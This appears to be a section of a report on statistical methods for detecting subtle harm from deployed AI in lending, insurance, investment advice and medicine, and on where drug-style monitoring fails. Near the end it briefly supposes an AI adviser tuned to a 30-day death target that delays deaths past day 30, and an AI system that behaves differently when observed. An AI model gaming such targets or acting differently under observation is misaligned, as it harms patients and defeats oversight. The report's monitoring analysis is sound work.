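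These tests detect unequal harm, so they can miss harm that falls on everyone. If an AI wrongly refused an extra five in every 100 applicants of each race, the refusal rates would rise from 10% and 15% to 15% and 20%. The ratio between them would fall from 1.5 to 1.33, making lending look fairer.

Most such tests use a completed set of decisions. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose testing many groups at once as complaints arrive. Their method divides each group's share of complaints by its share of applicants. A group that accounts for 5% of applicants and 8% of complaints has a ratio of 1.6.

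An auditor first chooses the largest ratio to tolerate, β. Each group starts with a score of 1, which changes after every complaint:

complaint from the group: new score = old score × [1 + λ(1 − βs)]

complaint from anyone else: new score = old score × (1 − λβs)

Here s is the group's share of applicants, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts as complaints arrive. With s = 5%, β = 1.2 and λ = 1, a complaint from the group multiplies the score by 1.94, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.94. If the group sends 6% of complaints, the largest share the auditor tolerates, the average factor is 1. The score is therefore an e-value, and the auditor can check it after every complaint. With 115 groups, an overall false-alarm rate of 10% and a Bonferroni correction, the alarm sounds when any group's score reaches 1,150.

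Dai and colleagues tried this on 2019 data from three of the largest US mortgage lenders, covering about 183,000 refused applicants. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They had no real complaints, so they simulated them under three assumptions about who complains:

| Who complains most | Complaints before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the first group flagged | Complaints before an alarm, β = 1.8 |
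|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy debts | 638 | 1.70 | about 16,400 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 | about 10,000 |
| People with unhealthy debts | 403 | 1.65 | about 4,600 |

A few hundred complaints were enough to find groups that faced 65 to 70% more of these refusals than average. The researchers also ran the test on real complaints about a different harm, heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. With β = 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports.

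The main assumption is that no group sends more than b times the average number of complaints per harm. If so, a group whose ratio is at least β has a relative risk of at least β/b. For example, a ratio of 1.75 with b = 1.25 implies a relative risk of at least 1.4. In practice nobody knows b. In the simulations it reached 1.4 even under the most favourable assumption, so an alarm at β = 1.2 did not guarantee any extra harm, although the flagged groups did suffer it. A second, faster test did worse. With β = 1.6 and people with unhealthy debts complaining most, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

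The definition of harm also has a weakness, because it counts these refusals as a share of the whole group. If a lender refused 10% of people with healthy debts in every group, a group where 80% had healthy debts would appear to suffer twice as much harm as a group where 40% did.

### Refused insurance claims

Medicare Advantage plans, private health insurance mainly for older Americans, require advance approval for many treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%.

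Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. That reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals, because nobody reviewed the 88.5% that went unappealed. The reversals amount to 9.3% of all refusals (11.5% × 80.7%). Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anything from 9% to 98%.

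People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which raises the reversal rate. KFF notes that a reversal can also mean the first request lacked the right paperwork. The rules for appeals also affect the rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds, which may encourage insurers to reverse refusals sooner.

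A random sample of refusals gives a much better estimate of how many are mistaken than appeals do. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) sampled 250 refusals from one week in June 2019 and had experts review the files. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. In the same year, according to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of the time, so appeals reversed about 6% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, about half of the mistaken refusals were never reversed.

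The best-known dispute over AI in this field concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit that began in 2023 say the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth replies that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. But medical directors could still rely on the tool's predictions, as doctors can rely on an AI's advice.

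PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95%* (2026) summarises a later report by the inspector general on requests for stays in nursing facilities. Insurers refused 12% of requests in June 2024 and reversed 95% of the refusals that people appealed. The contractor naviHealth, also a defendant in the lawsuit, handled about half of the requests. It refused 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal, according to DistilINFO. That is close to the figure for all insurers, so the reversals do little to show that naviHealth made worse decisions than others. Its refusal rate is more informative, because others must have refused about 10% of the requests they handled. But insurers may have sent naviHealth different kinds of patients, and the figures do not show how many refusals followed a prediction by the AI.

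An insurer could measure the AI's effect by showing staff its predictions for a random half of requests. Experts who did not know which half each request belonged to would then review a sample of the refusals. Detecting a rise in the share of wrong refusals from 13% to 18% would require reviewing about 820 refusals per group, and detecting a rise to 14% would require about 18,300. The insurer would also have to count wrong refusals per request, because the AI could increase their number without changing their share of refusals. If 13% of refusals were wrong in both groups but the AI raised refusals from 77 to 85 per 1,000 requests, wrong refusals would rise from 10 to 11 per 1,000.

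The lawsuit may never answer this question. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court let the plaintiffs seek evidence about nH Predict because they accuse UnitedHealth of breaking a promise that clinicians would make the decisions. They could prove this without showing that the AI led to any extra refusals. The two sides were still gathering evidence in September 2026, when the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (Georgetown Law, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026).

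### An adviser that costs clients 1% a year

Suppose an AI investment adviser lowers its clients' returns by one percentage point a year. After 30 years, they have about a quarter less money than they would have had. But a typical share portfolio has an annual volatility of about 15%, meaning that its return in a given year is often 15 points above or below its long-run average. The average shortfall reaches the 5% significance level after:

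years = (1.96 × volatility / yearly loss)² = (1.96 × 15/1)² ≈ 860

This calculation assumes that each year's return is independent of the others and that someone knows what the portfolio should have earned on average. Even after 860 years, the test has only 50% power. Reaching 80% power means replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which lengthens the wait to about 1,760 years.

Comparing the portfolio with a benchmark, such as a fund that holds similar shares, removes most of the noise because both rise and fall with the market. The remaining noise is the tracking error, which is how much the gap between the two typically varies from year to year. If it is 3%, the shortfall reaches significance after (1.96 × 3)² ≈ 35 years, again with 50% power, or 71 years for 80% power. After 35 years, the shortfall has already left a client with about 30% less than they would otherwise have had. The benchmark must also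 carry the same risks as the portfolio. If it held riskier shares, which tend to earn more over time, a harmless adviser would seem to cost its clients money.

A firm with 10,000 clients might hope to get an answer sooner by averaging their results. This works only if their gaps from the benchmark are largely independent:

| Correlation between clients' gaps | Tracking error of the average | Years until a 1% shortfall reaches significance |
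|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | less than 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 17 |
| 1 | 3% | 35 |

If the AI tells everyone to buy technology shares, the correlation between clients' results will be close to 1, so 10,000 clients will provide hardly more evidence than one. A few good years for technology would enrich them all and hide the harm. Patients from a single hospital pose the same problem, but less severely.

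Random assignment doesn't solve this problem if each adviser puts all its clients into the same shares. A firm that gave the AI to a random half of its clients and left the rest with its previous adviser would still be comparing just two portfolios.

Looking for the cause of a loss is often better than waiting for the loss to show up in returns. An adviser that moves clients from funds charging 0.2% a year to funds charging 1.2% costs them one percentage point a year, and a firm can see this from the fee schedule on the first day. The firm can add up trading costs and avoidable taxes in the same way. It can also give the same client profiles to the old and new versions of an AI and check whether the new one recommends more expensive funds or more frequent trading. These checks would not reveal that an AI picks slightly worse shares. Only returns can show that, and they do so quickly only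 if the AI makes many unrelated choices.

### What regulators now ask firms to monitor

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as financial losses, errors in accounts and poor business decisions, so its main concern is harm to the bank. It describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, which for a credit model means checking predicted defaults against actual ones. That would expose an AI that lends too freely, but not one that turns away people who would have repaid.

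The guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a conventional machine-learning credit score but not a chatbot that advises loan officers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

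Consumer regulators are more concerned with customers, but in 2026 they stopped using the evidence most likely to reveal subtle harm. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from the federal rules against credit discrimination, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* records. The rules had included the test since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under the test, a lender could break the law with a policy that disproportionately harmed one group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended the harm.

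The CFPB's rule change took effect on 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, Berry reported in August (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). An AI that refuses one group too often may leave no evidence of intent, only a difference in refusal rates. Opponents have challenged the CFPB's rule in two lawsuits, one filed in May (Consumer Finance Monitor) and the other in October (Rouzer).

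The bureau also decided in May that lenders' reports on small-business loans do not have to include prices or reasons for refusal. Without the reasons, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether an AI refuses sound businesses. In the European Union, the AI Act's monitoring duties will cover credit scoring from December 2027, but they do not require a comparison group.

Health insurance regulators come closest to tracking what happens to customers. Since March 2026, insurers in several federal programmes have had to publish their refusal rates and the share of refusals they reverse on appeal. KFF points out that insurers can combine all medical services into one percentage and leave out the number of requests. The rules also don't require them to show which decisions involved AI. Medicare's administrators are testing more detailed reports by plan and type of service, and expect to extend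 them to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. If insurers also had to report when each plan began using AI, researchers could compare changes in refusals between plans that had adopted it and plans that had not.

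## Where do the statistical methods break down for AI?

Drug monitoring relies on conditions that usually hold for drugs. A drug's formula stays the same for years, some patients don't take it, prescriptions show who does, and the drug has no part in writing the medical record. Often, none of these conditions holds for an AI system. Researchers can partly compensate, but mostly when an institution controls the AI.

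### The product keeps changing

Detecting a rise in bad outcomes from 10% to 10.5% takes 57,700 cases in each group. If the developer replaces the AI after 60 days, each group needs about 960 cases a day. A hospital with 100 suitable patients a day could supply 50 to each group, so about 20 such hospitals would have to take part. One hospital would collect only 3,000 patients per group in 60 days, enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 12.3%.

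The 60 days are only an example. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that new families of language models replace old ones every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years. Smaller changes can come more often. A consumer chatbot's version, instructions and safety filters may all change without notice, so researchers may not know when one version ended and the next began (*Testing the Black Box*, 2026).

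Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 62% had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, and half did not specify the version. The 22 trials of families still in development were about as up to date as other kinds of study, so the slowness of trials is not the main reason that trials test outdated models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues, in which developers update a model during a trial and researchers keep monitoring it.

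A hospital that pooled the versions would compare all patients treated with any version of the AI with patients treated without it. Over six versions of 60 days each, it would need only about 160 patients a day in each group. The comparison would measure the average effect of using whatever the developer supplies. A hospital needs that average to decide whether to keep buying the product, but it describes each version correctly only if they all have similar effects. Suppose five versions are harmless and the sixth raises the death rate from 10% to 13%. The pooled rate is 10.5%, so the hospital might abandon the product even though the version now in use is harmless. If one version raises the death rate by one percentage point and another lowers it by one point, the effects cancel out and the pooled rate doesn't change.

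Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves each version's result towards the average of all versions, and moves it further when the result is less certain:

estimate for a version = average + w × (the version's own result − average)

w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

Here σ is how much the true effects typically vary between versions, and SE is the standard error of the version's own result. With 9,600 patients per group, SE is about 0.44 percentage points. Suppose the average excess is 0.5 points and the newest version shows an excess of 1.5. If σ is 0.2 points, w is 0.17 and the estimate is about 0.7. If σ is 1 point, w is 0.84 and the estimate is about 1.3.

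The answer therefore depends heavily on σ, and six versions are only enough to estimate it roughly. A redesigned model may also differ from its predecessors more than they differed from one another. Replaying old cases through the old and new versions can help, because versions that give nearly identical advice probably have similar effects.

### Everyone uses the same few models

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of the US doctors it surveyed in early 2026 used AI for at least one purpose at work, up from 38% in 2023. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, so researchers who study that use can still find plenty of doctors for a comparison group, though they may not be able to for long.

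If 95% of patients received AI advice and 5% did not, detecting a rise in the death rate from 10% to 10.5% would take about 600,000 patients in total, five times as many as with equal groups. The few doctors who still avoided AI would probably also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Once every doctor used AI, researchers could compare death rates only with those from earlier years. Suppose better treatment alone would reduce the death rate by 2% a year, from 10% to 9.4% over three years. If AI made deaths 5% more frequent, the rate would be 9.9% instead, and the hospital would still see a slight improvement.

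When many institutions use the same model, they also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) both summarise 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, which can arise even when each institution sensibly chooses the model that looks most accurate. If hospitals all used the same model, comparing them would not reveal the harm, since each would have the same excess of deaths.

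Competition between models could let hospitals that use different ones compare results. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the most-named model family's share of mentions in medical research fell from 72% in early 2023 to 25% in mid-2026. This suggests that the market is becoming more varied, although research mentions don't measure hospital use. However, comparing hospitals would reveal only the difference between the models. If one model raised the death rate from 10% to 10.5% and the other raised it to 10.4%, detecting the difference would take nearly 1.5 million patients per group.

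Models from different companies may also share flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) notes that separately trained models often give very similar answers, but argues that whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of questions. But if both models always get the easiest 80% right and each guesses at random on the rest, they will agree on 90%. An agreement rate of 90% could therefore result from a shared flaw or from many easy questions.

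A hospital can protect itself by setting up a random holdout before all its doctors depend on the AI. This works for software the hospital installs and can switch off, but not for chatbots doctors and patients use on their own phones.

### Nobody knows who used it

Prescription records show which drug a doctor ordered and in what dose, though not whether the patient took it. AI use often leaves no such record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gathered concerns from about 200 outside experts and from staff at more than ten federal agencies, including that employees use AI through personal accounts their employers cannot see. Doctors often don't know about their patients' AI use either. In the AMA's survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably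 using AI, but 29% had never had a patient tell them so.

Hidden AI use in the comparison group makes it resemble the AI group. Suppose a hospital gives doctors an AI adviser for a random half of their patients, and the adviser raises those patients' death rate from 10% to 10.5%. If the doctors consult an equally harmful chatbot for 40% of the other patients, that group's death rate rises to 10.2%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.3, and detecting it takes about 162,000 patients per group instead of 57,700.

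Even a complete record of who used the AI would not show how closely they followed its advice. A hospital might compare patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors overruled it. Suppose the AI recommends sending 1,000 patients home. The doctors keep 100 who look especially ill, and 10 of them (10%) die. Of the 900 they send home, 27 (3%) die. Following the advice looks far safer, but some of the 27 might have survived in hospital. A random holdout avoids this mistake because it compares all patients in one group with all patients in the other, whatever their doctors did with the advice.

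Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record, called MedLog, for each use of AI in medicine. Its nine fields include the model version, the user, the patient, the AI's output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They tried it at four sites, ranging from 15 patients in Vietnam to 791,319 in New York.

In a Swiss intensive care unit, the log showed that 16.5% of an AI's alarms came within an hour of a patient's admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending those early alarms. The log also showed a fault that staff could not see: the AI's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory test got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

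MedLog is close to a prescription record for AI, and it would let researchers analyse each version separately. But a log does not create a comparison group, and it covers only the systems connected to it, so a question that a doctor typed into a private chatbot would be missing.

### The AI writes the medical record

AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and write the notes. Other software then suggests diagnosis codes based on those notes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at a cancer practice in which AI scribes raised recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They point out that the increase doesn't necessarily mean diagnoses were exaggerated, because busy doctors often leave long-standing conditions out of their notes.

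Either way, the additional diagnoses can hide harm, because risk adjustment relies largely on recorded diagnoses. Suppose 105 of 1,000 patients die when the risk model predicted 100, a ratio of 1.05. If an AI scribe records more illnesses in the same patients, the model may predict 105 deaths instead. The ratio becomes 1.00, which hides the five extra deaths. If the model predicts 110, the hospital will appear to be saving lives.

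Changes in record-keeping have had large effects on such ratios even without AI. *Resident-Led Clinical Documentation Improvement in Cardiology* describes a campaign by junior doctors to record the severity of heart disease more accurately. The adjusted mortality measure improved by 30.7%, probably in large part because of the better records, though the study had no control group. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* reports a 24% improvement in a similar measure. Fewer patients died, but expected deaths also rose, partly because hospitals were recording more of their patients' other illnesses. A record-keeping effect a quarter as large as either improvement would hide a 5% increase in deaths.

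How much AI has changed diagnosis codes so far is in dispute. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield health insurers. They looked at anaemia after childbirth, which can follow heavy bleeding and often requires a blood transfusion:

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
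|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, hospitals with fast growth in the code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, the same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At one hospital system with especially fast growth, an insurer's audit found that fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria for anaemia. This is good evidence that the codes had become unreliable there, but weak evidence that AI was responsible. Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing and did not measure which hospitals used it. They also grouped the hospitals by growth in the same code, which guaranteed that the groups would differ. The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, so some of their growth may have been catching up. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls insurers' accusations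 about AI unsubstantiated and says hospital patients have become older and sicker.

Other studies leave the same question open. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that the share of new-patient visits billed as complex rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that adopted AI scribes. But the study had no comparison group, and the billing rules changed in 2021. The University of California, San Francisco compared doctors who adopted scribes with doctors who did not. The adopters billed for more work each week, and insurers refused the same share of claims from both groups. The equal refusal rates suggest that the notes met insurers' standards, but not necessarily that they described patients accurately.

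Researchers can avoid much of the problem by adjusting only for facts the AI does not write, such as age, laboratory results and diagnoses from before its introduction. If the hospital assigns the AI adviser at random, researchers can compare death rates without adjustment, and deaths are hard to miscode.

Pain, confusion and minor complications are harder to count, because the notes may be the only evidence of them. Suppose an AI adviser raises the complication rate from 10% to 10.5%, but the same software omits one in 20 complications from the notes. The recorded rate would be 9.98%, which hides the increase. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky suggest random audits that compare recordings of visits with the signed notes. These audits would find such omissions, but not symptoms that the patient never mentioned.

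### Many small harms instead of one large one

A drug's harms usually follow from what it does in the body. Scientists had reason to watch for heart attacks and strokes in patients taking rofecoxib, for example, because of what they knew about the drug and blood clots. A general-purpose AI advises people on health, work, money and family disputes, so slightly poor advice could make many outcomes a little worse. Testing each outcome separately can miss this harm because each effect may be too small to detect.

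Suppose an AI makes each of 20 unrelated bad outcomes 5% more frequent, each has a base rate of 1%, and nobody suffers more than one of them. In total, 21% of people have a bad outcome instead of 20%. With 57,700 people per group, the chance of detecting the harm depends on the test:

| What the researchers test | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|
| One outcome chosen in advance | 13% |
| All 20 separately, with a Bonferroni correction | 25% |
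| The sum of the 20 squared differences, each measured in standard errors | 58% |
| The total number of bad outcomes | 99% |

Adding up the outcomes works best here because all 20 change in the same direction. If ten became 5% more frequent and ten 5% less frequent, the total would stay the same, and a test based on the total would detect nothing. The test of squared differences would still have a 58% chance of finding a change, because squaring removes the direction. But it would give equally strong results for an AI that made all 20 outcomes rarer, so researchers would have to look at the individual outcomes to see which way each had changed.

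A simple total of bad outcomes also counts a missed appointment as much as a death. Researchers can give serious outcomes more weight, but people will disagree about the weights, and whether the AI appears harmful can depend on which weights are used. Researchers also have to choose in advance which outcomes to count.

The practical obstacle is that no single institution sees all 20 outcomes. A hospital records a patient's readmission but not the same person's eviction or unpaid loan. Rao and colleagues quote a question from earlier work about how incident databases could capture harm that falls on thousands of people and may be invisible in each of them. Reports of single incidents probably can't capture it. National statistics offices could link health, court and tax records, just as they could match chatbot users with death records, but they would still need to know who had used the AI.

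### Who would connect the data?

AI developers have records of what their systems advised, while hospitals, courts and banks have records of the outcomes. Sharing these records is difficult even for those willing to do it. According to Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

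Few of those involved would gain from finding the harm. A developer that found five extra deaths per 1,000 patients could lose customers and face lawsuits, while a competitor that never looked would seem safer. A hospital would have to explain why it had bought the system. The experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and said that no one would build monitoring unless customers were willing to pay for it.

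In the dispute over diagnosis codes, insurers analysed three years of claims and sent a doctor to check patients' files because they were paying for the additional diagnoses. They put the cost of the anaemia code alone at $22 million. No company has the same financial incentive to detect a slight rise in deaths among patients who were already very ill, because no company is billed for those deaths.

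Regulators could change this by making linked data a condition of selling AI for high-risk uses, or public insurers could make it a condition of payment. Doctors might support such rules. In the AMA's survey, they ranked monitoring after release second, behind clear liability rules, among seven regulatory measures that would make them trust and adopt AI. Required data sharing would help researchers who already know which outcomes to examine, but it would not reveal harm in outcomes that nobody had thought to measure.

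Monitoring may even make those outcomes worse. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Shine (2012) warned in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* that hospitals whose income depends on their adjusted death rates may be tempted to turn away the sickest patients. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would die, and it refuses 20 who each have a 50% risk of death. Its expected death rate falls from 10% to 9.2% (90 of 980), although its treatment has not improved and the 20 patients still need care somewhere.

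Something similar could happen unintentionally with AI. A developer that keeps adjusting an adviser to reduce deaths within 30 days may end up with one that delays some deaths until after day 30 or leaves more survivors disabled. To check for this, a hospital could examine a random sample of patients from each group a year later. About 3,800 patients per group would be enough to detect a rise in severe disability from 10% to 12%, but detecting smaller increases would require far more patients, and the examinations would be expensive.

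Drug monitoring also assumes that a product does the same harm whether or not anyone is observing it, and an AI system that behaves differently when observed violates that assumption.
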